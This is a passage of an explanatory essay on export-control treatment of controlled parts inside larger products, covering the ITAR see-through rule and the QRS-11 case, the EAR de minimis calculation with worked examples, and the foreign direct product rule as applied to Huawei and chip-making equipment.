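To decide whether a component is the principal element, officials weigh its quantity, value and technological know-how, along with any other special circumstances. The note sets no numerical thresholds. Suppose a company bolts a controlled laser worth €95,000 to a steel table worth €5,000 and sells the result as a demonstration stand. The stand should be treated like the laser, because the laser accounts for almost all of the value and know-how and a technician can unbolt it. If a €1 million hospital scanner contains the same laser, the laser's small share of the value is a reason not to treat the scanner like the laser. An official might still hesitate if the laser embodied most of the scanner's know-how, or if the buyer ordered far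 more scanners than it had hospitals.

This test lets officials use common sense, but two officials can reach different conclusions about the same goods. The MTCR's rule is more predictable and much stricter, because including a Category I item makes the whole system Category I, however small the item's share of the system's value.

### The see-through rule and the QRS-11

The ITAR are stricter still. A part on the Munitions List stays under the ITAR after a manufacturer builds it into another product, unless the regulations specifically provide otherwise. This "see-through rule" applies regardless of the part's share of the product's value and whether or not the part can be removed. A foreign manufacturer that fits one listed American sensor in a civil aircraft may therefore need the State Department's approval to sell the aircraft to another country.

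The EAR generally start from the opposite position. Under BIS's *Part 770*, which interprets the control list, a ball bearing built into a machine "loses its identity as a bearing", and the exporter classifies the machine. Some items are exceptions, such as encryption items, which are generally assessed under the encryption entries even when they are inside a computer. American technology also keeps its American origin when engineers abroad redraw it or mix it with technology from elsewhere. For foreign-made goods, the EAR often use a percentage test, which the next section describes.

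The best-known dispute over the see-through rule concerned the QRS-11, a sensor that its manufacturer, BEI Technologies, called a "gyro on a chip". It weighed 2 ounces, measured an inch across and sold for less than $2,000, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine* (2006). FlightGlobal's *US State Department alleges violations concerning export of micro-electromechanical technology in airliners* reported that BEI's technology was used commercially before it was used militarily. The French company Thales used the chip in a standby cockpit instrument for several Airbus, Boeing, Bombardier and Embraer aircraft. The chip was also in the Maverick missile's guidance system.

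The State Department ruled on the chip's status in 1993, according to The Spokesman-Review. Between 2000 and 2003, Boeing still shipped 94 commercial jets abroad with the chip in their flight boxes. It sent 19 of them to China, which was especially serious because of the ban on exporting listed defence items there. According to Learn Export Compliance's trade-law blog post *Boeing, Goodrich and L-3 get 22 million dollars in QRS-11 penalties*, Boeing kept exporting after the State Department told it to stop, because its lawyers believed the department had no jurisdiction.

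Boeing argued on practical grounds that an enemy who wanted the chip had easier ways to get it than buying a $60 million jet and taking the flight box apart. The chip made up less than one part in 30,000 of the aircraft's price, and under the European note it could hardly have been the principal element. The MTCR's inheritance rule would not have applied either, since the Annex places gyros in Category II. But the see-through rule did not allow for Boeing's argument. The argument also had a weakness, since airlines need spare instruments and a buyer who wanted the chip might have looked for a spare box instead of an aircraft.

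The dispute peaked in the autumn of 2003, when two Boeing 737s could go to China only after President Bush signed a last-minute waiver at the request of Boeing's chief executive. In January 2004 the government decided that the chip would stay on the Munitions List on its own but count as a commercial item once built into a commercial jet's flight box. Learn Export Compliance describes the change as applying to chips incorporated into a commercial aircraft, rather than into its flight box. The difference could matter for a spare flight box shipped by itself.

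The change did not excuse the earlier shipments. In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $15 million, out of a possible maximum of $43 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Fined Over Export of Products With Military Uses* called it one of the largest fines for violations of the arms export law. Boeing also had to appoint an outside compliance officer and hire independent auditors. Goodrich and L-3 Communications settled related allegations for another $7 million. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2006) concluded that even minor components carry risk when companies use them in both military and commercial products.

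The 2013 definition might have released a similar chip from the Munitions List if the government had relied on a general phrase about parts for missiles, because the chip was already used in civil aircraft in production. If the list instead described the chip directly, without using "specially designed", the releases would not help and the see-through rule would apply as before.

### Designing out American parts

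A foreign manufacturer can avoid the see-through rule by not using listed American parts. The industry calls the resulting products "ITAR-free", and European companies have marketed satellites under that label. A satellite may be built in one country, sold to a second and launched from a third, and a single listed American valve or sensor can mean that each step requires State Department approval. A satellite maker may therefore save money overall by buying a similar European part, even at a higher price, because it avoids the costs of licences and delays.

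The US government acknowledged this effect when BIS explained the 2013 reform and listed a weaker incentive for foreign manufacturers to "design out" American content and services among the expected benefits. This is good evidence that officials considered the incentive real and damaging to American industry, but weaker evidence of how much business was lost, since BIS was making the case for its own reform and gave no figure. In the QRS-11 case, a part costing under $2,000 held up aircraft worth tens of millions, which shows why a cautious buyer might design out American parts even without a clear estimate of the risk.

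Defenders of the see-through rule can reply that it was meant to be strict, because its purpose is to keep American military technology under American control wherever it goes. A foreign satellite that contains no such technology does not defeat that purpose, even if an American supplier has lost a sale. On this view, a manufacturer that switches suppliers is complying with the policy.

The reply's strength depends on how good the foreign replacement is. If it is clearly worse, the United States has kept its advantage at some commercial cost. If it is equally good, the buyer gets the capability anyway, and the United States loses the sale and its influence over where the product goes. The rule may even help foreign suppliers catch up by giving them a protected group of customers. The 2013 reform was consistent with this reasoning. It kept the strict law for items that give a critical military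 advantage and moved many others to the EAR, which often does not control foreign products containing a small amount of American content.

### Goods shipped in pieces

The tests above assume that the exporter knows which product to classify. A seller who ships a machine in crates, or sends its parts in separate consignments, raises a further question. Part 770 of the EAR answers it in several specific interpretations:

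- **A complete machine shipped unassembled.** The rule concerns bearings. If a bearing travels as a component of a complete "knocked-down" machine, the complete machine is the item subject to licence requirements. Taking a machine apart for shipment does not turn it into a collection of parts.
- **Parts already built into a machine.** The machine's licence or exception covers them if they are its normal and usual components, or if the exporter has not built them in as a device to evade a licence requirement.
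- **Spares and replacements.** The exporter classifies these as parts, even when they travel with the machine they are meant for.
- **A machine tool and its control unit.** On an application for the whole system, the exporter classifies the two separately, and if either needs a licence, so does the whole. If the exporter ships one of them separately, it classifies that component "without regard to the other parts of a possible system".
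- **Unfinished military parts.** A casting or forging counts as a 600 series item once its shape, material, mechanical properties or function clearly identify it as one. A seller cannot avoid control by leaving the last holes undrilled.

The rules for machine tools treat the same equipment differently depending on whether it is shipped as one system or separately. Suppose the control unit needs a licence for a certain country and the machine tool does not. The exporter needs a licence for the whole system if it ships them as one, but only for the control unit if it ships them separately. The gap is small in this case because the sensitive component is controlled either way.

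The gap could be larger where items are controlled only in combination. Under Part 770, a computer with add-on motion control boards may count as a controlled unit for machine tools even when neither the computer nor the boards would be controlled alone. But if one company sold the computer and another sold the boards, an official who applied the separate-shipment approach would look at each item alone. That approach is written for machine tools and control units, so applying it here is an inference. The EAR also prohibit deliberate evasion, which would matter if one exporter split an order to avoid a licence. The prohibition may do little when the buyer divides the order between unwitting sellers, as the refused buyer of the aircraft did.

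The introduction and definitions of the MTCR Annex have no equivalent rule on unassembled goods, and neither do the general notes in the 2004 edition of the EU list. The missile regime's structure partly compensates, because a complete rocket shipped in pieces would still include stages, motors and a guidance set, several of which are likely to be Category I items themselves. The Annex also treats assembly as a phase of production, so instructions for assembling a listed system can count as controlled technology unless they are already public. A supplier who can sell every part without a licence may therefore still need one to explain how to assemble them.

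## The de minimis rule: how much controlled content a foreign product may contain

The EAR generally apply a percentage test to foreign products with American parts, instead of the ITAR's see-through rule. A product made abroad stays outside the EAR if controlled US content makes up no more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. Lawyers call this the de minimis rule, after a Latin phrase for matters too small to concern the law.

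### A compromise with allies

Until March 1987 the EAR had no such allowance. A foreign manufacturer that used a single US-origin part, however small, had to consider US law each time it exported the finished product. BIS's *De Minimis U.S. Content in Foreign Made Items* (2008) recounts that allied governments objected strongly and that the disagreement became a major trade dispute. To settle it, the US government published thresholds for physical goods on 23 March 1987. In 1996 it extended the thresholds to software and technology and introduced the name "de minimis".

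The percentage was therefore first meant to settle how much American content entitles the United States to regulate a sale between two other countries. BIS explains the thresholds by pointing to the dispute with allies and does not estimate how much American content makes a product dangerous.

### The calculation

A foreign manufacturer does the calculation itself, separately for each destination. The method is in BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734—Guidelines for De Minimis Rules*, and comes down to five steps:

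1. Check whether the finished product would need a licence for the destination if it were subject to the EAR. If it would not, there is nothing to calculate.
2. Find every US-origin item in the product and classify it. Count an item only if it would need a licence to travel to that destination by itself, in the form in which the manufacturer received it.
3. Value the counted items at their fair market price in the country where the manufacturer makes the product. This is usually what the manufacturer paid.
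4. Divide that sum by the fair market price of the product in the country where it is sold, and multiply by 100.
5. Compare the result with 25%, or with 10% if the destination is in Country Group E:1 or E:2, the groups for state sponsors of terrorism and countries under a US embargo. At or below the figure, the product is not subject to the EAR.

A US item counts as "incorporated" in a foreign product if it is essential to the product's functioning, customarily included in the sale and re-exported with the product. Before 2008, BIS did not treat accessories as incorporated if they were merely mounted in the same rack as the product or connected to it by cable. Now an American cooling unit that stands beside a foreign scanner can count as part of it, provided the scanner cannot run without the unit and the maker always supplies it.

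Step 2 does not depend on who the buyer is. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive specified items, in some cases every item subject to the EAR. An American company may therefore be unable to send such an organisation an ordinary pump. But if the pump could go to other buyers in the same country without a licence, it does not count as controlled content, and a foreign machine containing many such pumps may stay within the threshold. BIS defends this by saying that the calculation is meant to identify products whose American content is significant in value and sensitive for the country concerned. The restrictions on particular users, like the rest of the EAR, apply to the product only if it exceeds the threshold.

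### One machine, three destinations

Suppose a German company sells a machine for $200,000. It contains a US laser module worth $30,000, a US control unit worth $24,000 and ordinary US parts worth $40,000 classified as EAR99. The laser needs a licence for Country A but not for Country B, and the control unit needs one for both. Country C is under a US embargo, so all the US content needs a licence. The machine itself would need a licence for all three countries if it were subject to the EAR.

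| Destination | US content that counts | Share of $200,000 | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | Laser and control unit, $54,000 | 27% | 25% | Subject to the EAR |
| Country B | Control unit, $24,000 | 12% | 25% | Outside the EAR |
| Country C | All US parts, $94,000 | 47% | 10% | Subject to the EAR |

The company can sell to Country B without an American licence, although the machine bound for Country A is identical. The 12% share is acceptable for Country B but would be too high for Country C, even if the ordinary parts did not count.

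Now suppose that the German company raises its price by 8%, to $216,000. The American parts, at $54,000, are then exactly 25% of the price, which is the most the rule allows. The machine therefore falls outside the EAR for Country A and no longer needs an American licence, although the laser, the control unit and the customer are the same. Adding a German loading arm worth $16,000 would have the same effect. So would a $4,000 supplier's discount on the American parts, because $50,000 is exactly 25% of the original price.

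Exchange rates can do this too. If the company charges €200,000 and pays for its American parts in dollars, the share for Country A is exactly 25% when a euro buys $1.08 and almost 26% when it buys $1.04.

BIS limits how far companies can manipulate the calculation. If a manufacturer trades at special low prices with a supplier or buyer in the same group, the calculation must use the price that an unaffiliated customer would pay. Companies may not depreciate the values. They may use historic or projected figures, so they do not have to recalculate whenever exchange rates move, but projections are valid only as long as they match the company's records. These limits do not stop a genuine price rise from changing the result, because the rule is based on market prices.

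The threshold also changes the incentive to design out American parts. Under the see-through rule, a manufacturer gains nothing until it removes every listed part. With the threshold, the German company can free its sales to Country A by replacing only $4,000 of its $54,000 in controlled content, and can keep buying the rest from American suppliers.

### When the product is still American

The percentage test applies only to foreign-made products, and the EAR define neither "foreign made" nor "U.S. origin". In February 2026 that gap cost Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, just over $252 million. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) reports that in 2020 BIS imposed licence requirements on the company's sales to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, first by letter and then by adding SMIC to the Entity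 List. Applied Materials began partly building machines in the United States, shipping them to its South Korean subsidiary for final assembly and testing, and sending them on to SMIC from there.

The company considered the machines foreign-made and calculated that their controlled US content was below 25%. It based their origin on a customs-law test, "substantial transformation", which assigns goods to the country where they become something new. Its version of the test relied heavily on the hours of labour spent in South Korea. BIS replied that the EAR does not contain this test. Most of the parts added in South Korea had also come from the United States, so BIS considered that the work there had produced no foreign-made item into which American content could be incorporated. It therefore treated all 56 shipments, worth about $126 million, as American goods, regardless of their percentage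 of controlled content.

Wiggin and Dana's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* notes that the penalty, twice the value of the transactions, was the legal maximum. BIS did not state how much foreign input would have been enough. The decision poses little risk to a manufacturer whose machine is largely foreign and has modest American content, but a manufacturer that ships American subassemblies abroad to be bolted together can no longer assume that it may use the 25% figure.

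### Software and technology

Physical goods have invoices and can be in only one place. Software and technical knowledge are harder to value, and BIS has separate rules for them.

Software counts as "bundled" with a foreign product if it is configured for that product and re-exported with it, even if nobody has installed it yet. BIS gives the example of a printer driver, which the buyer loads onto a computer. Before 2008 the manufacturer had to calculate the US share separately for goods and for software, but it can now calculate the driver's value as a share of the printer's. For example, a foreign instrument worth $50,000 with $3,000 of controlled US hardware and a $1,000 US driver has a combined share of 8%. If it is going to an embargoed country, the instrument and driver are outside the EAR, although Treasury Department sanctions may still forbid the sale if an American company owns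 the seller.

Bundling is available only for software that is EAR99 or that BIS controls solely for anti-terrorism reasons. BIS excluded more sensitive programs because some of them can enhance the capabilities of equipment controlled for the same reasons. Upgrades and copies for additional users count as separate exports, so a seller cannot use the sale of one machine to exempt a large volume of software.

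A different calculation applies when a foreign developer builds US software into its own program. The program is valued at the total of orders already received plus an estimate of all future sales. Suppose a developer pays $100,000 for a controlled American library and has orders worth $250,000. The controlled share is 40%. If the developer can also document expected sales of another $350,000, the share falls to just under 17%, which puts the program outside the EAR for most countries.

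The same percentages apply when a foreign company mixes American technology with its own or draws on it, but the company must first send BIS a one-time report. The report describes the foreign technology, its fair market value and how the company calculated that value. It need not name the end users, because the government uses it only to check the calculation. If BIS has not contacted the company within 30 days, the company may rely on its figures.

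Companies once had to file the same report for software. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State reviewed many of these reports and concluded that companies were doing the calculation correctly, so BIS dropped the requirement in 2008. It kept the requirement for technology because it had received too few technology reports to judge, and because the scope and value of technology are harder to determine.

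American technology that engineers abroad use only to design or make a physical product does not count as content of that product. A machine designed entirely from American drawings and built from European parts has a US share of zero. The EAR address such products in a separate rule, based on the tools and technology used to make them.

### Products with no allowance

For some combinations of content, product and destination, BIS sets the threshold at zero, so that any amount of the specified US content brings the foreign product under the EAR. The main ones in force in August 2026 were these:

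| US content | Foreign product and destination |
|---|---|
| Military items in the 600 series, and spacecraft items | Any product bound for a country under a US arms embargo, such as China |
| Minor ".y" parts in those series | Any product bound for China, Russia, Belarus or Country Groups E:1 and E:2 |
| Controlled encryption technology | Encryption technology for any destination |
| Certain technology for the hot section of jet engines | Technology that engineers abroad have redrawn, used or consulted, for any destination |
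| Listed semiconductors other than memory | Computers above a performance limit bound for a specified group of countries, with a lower limit for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria |
| Any integrated circuit in the list's electronics, computer or telecommunications categories | Specified chip-making machines bound for Macau or a country under a US arms embargo |

The regulation does not explain these choices, but the conditions attached to them suggest why a percentage would not have served.

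The military entries protect an embargo. If the 25% level applied, a foreign aircraft builder could deliver American military components to China inside an aircraft that the United States would never have licensed. BIS's 2015 summary, *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, gives 25% as the level for 600 series parts going to countries not under an arms embargo. So when the 2013 reform moved a part from the Munitions List to the 600 series, foreign manufacturers gained an allowance for sales to those countries, while the United States kept the equivalent of the see-through rule for embargoed ones. The summary also lists the QRS-11 gyro chip as ineligible for de minimis treatment even in a commercial aircraft, where its share of the value would have been too small to exceed a percentage limit. By August 2026 the chip was no longer among the exceptions.

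Encryption and jet-engine technology is sensitive because of the knowledge it contains. A few pages on how to cool a turbine blade may be worth little as a share of a foreign engine programme but still be essential to making the engine work, and once a foreign engineer has learned from them, that knowledge cannot be removed. For encryption products and software, as distinct from technology, BIS relies more on prior review than on the size of the controlled share. Many such items can use the ordinary percentages if BIS has already classified or authorised them, and certain published source code does not count towards the total.

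The processors that give a computer its performance could make up a small share of its price, even in a very powerful machine, because the buyer also pays for cabinets, cooling, storage and installation. BIS therefore looks at the computer's performance and at whether it contains listed American semiconductors.

BIS added the chip-making entries in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). For these entries, the zero level gives the United States a legal basis for controlling a machine made in Japan or the Netherlands because it contains an American chip. It has little to do with protecting the chip itself, since no one would buy a large machine for etching silicon wafers to extract an ordinary controller chip. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that BIS also told exporters to presume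 that all chip-making equipment contains a US-origin chip, and concludes that the new rules affect virtually every such machine in the world.

A zero de minimis level for one type of lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on wafers, supports this reading. It does not apply if the country from which the machine was first exported has put that type on its own control list, as Japan did in 2023 and the Netherlands in 2024. The United States therefore uses the zero level to claim jurisdiction only when the exporting country has not controlled that type of machine.

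BIS has since widened the zero level. BIS's *De minimis U.S. content* records that in January 2025 the zero level covered a broad range of other chip-making equipment only for certain buyers on the Entity List. By August 2026 it also covered equipment going to a plant in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, if the exporter knew the plant would use it to make advanced logic or memory chips.

Under the November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips, whether a product can pass the de minimis test depends partly on its use. Suppose a company outside the United States fits $2 million worth of covered US-origin chips into a prefabricated data-centre unit worth $10 million. The chips make up 20% of the unit's value, so it would pass the ordinary test for most countries. But if the company knows that the data centre will give a Chinese-headquartered customer more computing power than the rule allows,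 it may not rely on that test. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls this effectively a see-through provision, which applies when anyone re-exporting or transferring the chips, at any point in the supply chain, has that knowledge. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by not asking.

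BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) presents the rule as an extension of existing limits on direct sales to the same companies. A percentage threshold fits that aim poorly, because the rule is meant to limit how much computing power a customer can use, and the chips deliver the same power whether they make up 20% or 80% of the price of the building's equipment.

### China's 0.1% threshold

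China adopted its own percentage threshold in its dispute with the United States. On 9 October 2025 its Ministry of Commerce announced controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, lasers and many electronic parts. Under the plan, from 1 December 2025 foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods made outside China if listed rare-earth materials of Chinese origin made up 0.1% or more of the goods' value.

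The 0.1% threshold is 250 times lower than the usual American threshold of 25%. On a $200,000 machine, the American threshold allows $50,000 of controlled content, while the 0.1% threshold is reached at $200. But the two thresholds apply to very different inputs. A manufacturer may need only a few dollars' worth of a rare-earth metal to make a motor or sensor that will not work without it, so a 25% threshold on such materials would catch almost nothing. The ministry kept a value test but set the threshold low enough to cover these cheap inputs. This put a much heavier burden on foreign companies, which would have had to trace very small quantities of metal through several layers of suppliers. America's allies had made a similar complaint about trivial amounts of US content before 1987.

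The ministry suspended the controls on 7 November 2025, after a trade truce between the two governments and before the 0.1% threshold took effect. The suspension was to last until 10 November 2026. Companies whose products contain Chinese rare earths can check the ministry's current announcements to see whether it continued after that date.

### Does value track importance?

A percentage of value is a sensible measure of control only if the more expensive content tends to matter more. In the worked example, a machine's legal status changed because of its price. Three other features of the calculation further weaken the connection between price and importance.

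The same part is less controlled in a more expensive product. An American gyroscope worth $5,000 that needs a licence for the destination makes up 33% of the value of a $15,000 surveying instrument, so the instrument is subject to the EAR. In a $50,000 survey drone it makes up 10%, so the drone is not. The drone's buyer gets the same gyroscope, which may be no harder to remove, and a more capable product.

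Electronic components also tend to get cheaper for the same performance. If a processor that cost $30,000 now costs $10,000, its share of a $200,000 machine drops from 15% to 5%. The allowance therefore becomes more generous over time, even if no official decides to change it.

Finally, the percentage is calculated separately for each product, however many the buyer orders. A $200,000 machine with $40,000 of controlled content has a share of 20%. Each machine in an order of a hundred has the same share, although together they carry $4 million of controlled content to the same customer. Small pieces are added together only within a single product, where ten American parts worth 3% each come to 30%, even though none of them would matter alone.

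The best defence of the percentage is that companies outside the United States can apply it without American supervision. They can work from their price lists and invoices, so accountants in Seoul and Munich should reach the same answer. The European note on principal elements, by contrast, depends on each official's judgement. The reviews of software reports also support the American approach, because officials from three departments found that companies were calculating correctly.

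This defence is weaker than it looks because the calculation takes more than division. A manufacturer must first classify each American part and check it against each destination. With 60 American parts and 20 export markets, it may need up to 1,200 checks, and the results can change whenever BIS amends its list. American exporters and their foreign customers have told BIS that the process is complicated and cumbersome, which gives manufacturers another reason to design out American parts.

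A better argument is that the percentage doesn't have to measure importance by itself, because step 2 of the calculation already filters for sensitivity by counting only parts that would need a licence for the destination country. The percentage then limits American jurisdiction over foreign products that contain those parts. A share of value is a reasonable way for allies to settle jurisdiction, since an American claim over a product that is 60% American is easier to defend than one over a product that is 2% American, whatever the product can do.

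A percentage threshold works poorly when BIS wants to keep a capability from a particular buyer, because a cheap part can be decisive. BIS has responded by setting the threshold at zero for the cases it has identified, from turbine technology to chip-making machines. Lowering the general percentage would not achieve the same thing. The QRS-11 made up a far smaller share of a Boeing jet's price than even China's 0.1% threshold. To control a part like that, a regulator has to name it, and so has to know beforehand which cheap parts matter.

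## The foreign direct product rule: control through tools and technology

A chip that contains no American parts passes the de minimis test, even if its designers used American software and a Taiwanese factory etched its circuits with American machines. BIS covers such products with the foreign direct product rule, which brings a foreign-made item under the EAR because of the technology, software or equipment used to make it.

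The foreign direct product rule is a set of rules, all in section 734.9 of the EAR. BIS gathered them there in February 2022 and had amended the section 15 times by the end of September 2025.

### A two-part test

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2026) divides each rule into two parts. The product scope concerns how an item was made and, in many of the rules, what kind of item it is. The destination or end-user scope concerns where the item is going or who is involved in the sale. An item that meets both parts of any one rule is subject to the EAR, but the exporter has to check separately whether it needs a licence.

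An item meets the product scope most simply if it is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software. The EAR define a direct product as the immediate product, including a process or service, that comes directly from using the technology or software. If a Korean company builds a pump from controlled American drawings, the pump is a direct product of those drawings, but a chemical that a customer later moves through the pump is not.

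An item can also qualify if the factory that made it, or a "major component" of that factory, is itself a direct product of specified US technology. A major component is equipment outside the United States that is essential to producing an item, including testing equipment. An etching machine designed by an American company is a direct product of American technology, so the chips that a Taiwanese factory makes with it can meet the test. Most of the rules expressly cover such machines whether they were built in the United States or abroad.

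The rule sets no percentage threshold for tools. Suppose a factory needs 400 machines to make a chip, and only one of them derives from the specified US technology. The chip can still meet the product scope if that machine is essential.

Since December 2024, two of the rules have also covered equipment that contains a chip from such a factory. Suppose an American company designs an etching machine, a Taiwanese factory uses it to make a simple control chip, and a Japanese company puts the chip into a machine for coating silicon wafers. The coating machine can now meet the product scope because the etching machine helped make its chip.

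### From a written promise to a named company

The national security rule, the oldest of the rules, is much narrower. Lawyers usually date it to 1959. When an American company shares certain sensitive technology abroad, the recipient may have to promise in writing not to send the technology or its direct product to particular countries. The rule applies only to products of technology that requires this kind of promise. The product must also be on the Commerce Control List for national security reasons and be going to a country in one of three groups, which include China and Russia. The manufacturer has therefore usually agreed to the restriction in advance.

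Two similar rules, for the 600 series and for spacecraft, followed with the reform of 2013 and its sequel.

The rule became famous through a change concerning Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, so American suppliers needed licences to sell to it. But Huawei designed many of its own chips and had them made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company and the world's largest contract chip manufacturer. Those chips contained too little US content to exceed the de minimis threshold and generally fell outside the national security rule, so TSMC could keep delivering them.

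In May 2020 BIS extended the product rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs on equipment derived from US technology. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed. BIS closed that gap in August 2020 by covering sales in which Huawei took part, whoever had designed the chip.

The rule now applies to companies marked "Footnote 1" on the Entity List, which are Huawei and its affiliates. The US technology behind the product must fall under specified electronics, computer and telecommunications entries, some of which are among the most lightly controlled. The product itself can be quite ordinary, and even an unfinished silicon wafer counts. The rule covers sales in which a Footnote 1 company is the purchaser, an intermediary or the final user. It also covers sales to anyone else if the seller knows that the product will go into equipment that Huawei makes,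 buys or orders.

The national security rule covers sensitive products bound for many countries, while the Huawei rule covers nearly any chip but only one corporate group.

### Russia, supercomputers and chip-making machines

BIS used the same two parts in different combinations after 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it issued one rule covering a wide range of listed goods going to Russia and another covering any product made with listed US technology and going to military buyers. It later added Belarus and occupied Crimea, and in 2023 it issued a separate rule for Iran.

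In October 2022 BIS added rules for advanced computing chips and for supercomputers in China, explaining that many of the chips it wanted to control came from foreign manufacturers that relied on American software, technology or tools. It also widened the product rule for certain Entity List companies, now marked "Footnote 4". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* reports that BIS later applied this mark to two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in total. As a result, foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, needed a licence to send chips to these entities. The factory is a practical place to apply the control because a Chinese company that designs its own chip may need no American chip.

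Two rules issued in December 2024 moved the control from chips to the machines that make them. One covers named types of equipment bound for Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The other covers a broad range of other equipment for chip plants marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. BIS later extended the second rule, along with its zero de minimis level, to unlisted advanced chip plants in those places, so a company could no longer avoid it by moving production to a new plant.

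Twelve rules remain in force after the November 2026 changes. In every case the product must also have the required link to US technology, software or equipment.

| Rule | Foreign products covered | Destination or buyer |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Items controlled for national security | China, Russia and others in three country groups |
| Military items | Items in the 600 series | Countries in six groups |
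| Spacecraft | Listed spacecraft items | Arms-embargoed countries and state sponsors of terrorism |
| Footnote 1 | Any item | Huawei and its affiliates |
| Footnote 4 | Any item | Marked companies, including some chip developers |
| Footnote 5 | A broad range of chip-making equipment | Marked plants, and other advanced chip plants in Macau and arms-embargoed countries |
| Russia and Belarus | Listed items and those in two supplementary lists | Russia, Belarus and occupied Crimea |
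| Russian and Belarusian military buyers | Any item | Marked military and procurement organisations |
| Supercomputer | Any item | Supercomputers in China or Macau, including their repair |
| Advanced computing | AI chips and certain related items | Worldwide |
| Iran | Most listed items and one supplementary list | Iran and its government |
| Chip-making equipment | Named types of machine | Macau and arms-embargoed countries |

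A thirteenth rule, for AI model weights, disappeared when BIS rescinded most of the *AI Diffusion Rule*. The *AI Diffusion Rule* had also rewritten the advanced computing rule in January 2025. BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement but kept the advanced computing rule's worldwide scope, which Morrison Foerster considers a major development. An AI chip in Germany can therefore be subject to the EAR even if its delivery there needed no licence, and BIS can apply its later restrictions on resale or remote access to that chip.

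A September 2025 rule, now on hold, would extend the Entity List product rules to any foreign company at least half owned by one or more listed companies. If a Footnote 5 company owned 30% of a chip plant and another Entity List company owned 25%, the Footnote 5 rule would cover the plant. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postpones the change until 10 January 2027.

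### One chip and two buyers

Suppose a French company uses American software to design an ordinary chip for office routers. A foundry in Taiwan makes the chip on American machines. The chip contains no American parts and is not on the Commerce Control List. The foundry has two buyers, a router manufacturer in Germany and Huawei in China.

The German sale falls outside the EAR. The chip is within the product scope of the Footnote 1 rule because of how the foundry makes it, but the rule does not apply because the German company is not a Footnote 1 company and its routers are not for one. The national security and advanced computing rules do not apply because they do not cover this kind of chip.

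The Huawei sale is subject to the EAR and needs a licence, although the chip is identical. If the foundry ships without one, it breaks American law, even though the product has never been in the United States.

The sale to the German buyer also falls under the Footnote 1 rule if the foundry knows that the chips will go into routers Huawei has ordered. As under the remote-access rule, ignoring strong signs of such an order would not protect the foundry.

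Suppose the French company designs an AI chip powerful enough to fall under the advanced computing rule. The chip is subject to the EAR whoever buys it. Shipping it to Germany would not by itself trigger a licence requirement, but the foundry must also consider who designed it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that foundries need a licence to ship certain advanced chips anywhere if the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". A French designer might qualify as authorized, but an Israeli designer cannot and needs approved status to avoid the requirement.

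A sale of the AI chip to China would need a licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review. This affects how officials decide an application, but the product rule still gives them authority over a chip from Taiwan.

### What happened to Huawei

The rule quickly disrupted Huawei's chip supply. TSMC stopped accepting new orders from Huawei in May 2020 and made its last deliveries in mid-September, when the transition period ended. In August, the head of Huawei's consumer business said that production of the company's most advanced phone chips would stop in September.

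Huawei's revenue grew by 3.8% in 2020, to 891 billion yuan, while the company still had stocks of chips, and then fell by 29% in 2021, to 637 billion yuan. Revenue in the consumer division, which mainly sells phones, fell from 483 billion to 243 billion yuan, about 94% of the decline. Sales to telecommunications operators fell by only 7%, and sales to other businesses rose slightly. This pattern fits a shortage of advanced chips, which phones need in large numbers, better than a general collapse in demand for Huawei's products.

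But the product rule was only one cause of the decline. Huawei's phones had already lost Google's apps and services after the 2019 listing, which hurt sales outside China. In late 2020 Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, so its 2021 accounts no longer included Honor's sales. Huawei said it sold the brand because of component shortages, so the rule probably contributed to that loss too. Several governments had also restricted Huawei's network equipment for security reasons, and Chinese operators spent less on new 5G networks in 2021.

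Some of these causes are hard to separate. Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks after its cyber security agency concluded that the American rule would make Huawei's future equipment harder to assess. Huawei therefore seems to have lost some customers as an indirect result of the rule. The US government also licensed some sales, including Qualcomm's 4G phone chips, so a complete cut-off would have caused Huawei larger losses.

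Huawei recovered in part by finding a manufacturer in China. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. Outside analysts judged that the chip came from a 7-nanometre process, roughly two generations behind the best then in production. Huawei's revenue reached 862 billion yuan in 2024, about 3% below its 2020 level, helped by newer businesses such as car technology. TSMC also turned out to have made chips that reached Huawei through an intermediary.

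The SMIC chips show a limit of the Footnote 1 rule, which applies to factories in China as well as in Taiwan. If SMIC used covered American machines to make chips for Huawei without a licence, it was in the same legal position as TSMC would have been. But TSMC depends on new American machines and American customers, and it gave up Huawei, which had brought in about a seventh of its revenue. SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020 and had much less American business left to lose. The Chinese government also wanted it to supply Huawei.

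Production volume is a better measure of later Chinese progress than a single phone. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls were working, but even a figure several times higher would have been far below the millions of AI chips Nvidia was selling. Controls on machines and memory, which came later than the Huawei rule, probably explain much of the shortfall. The Huawei rule's clearest effect was to interrupt Huawei's supply between 2020 and 2023.

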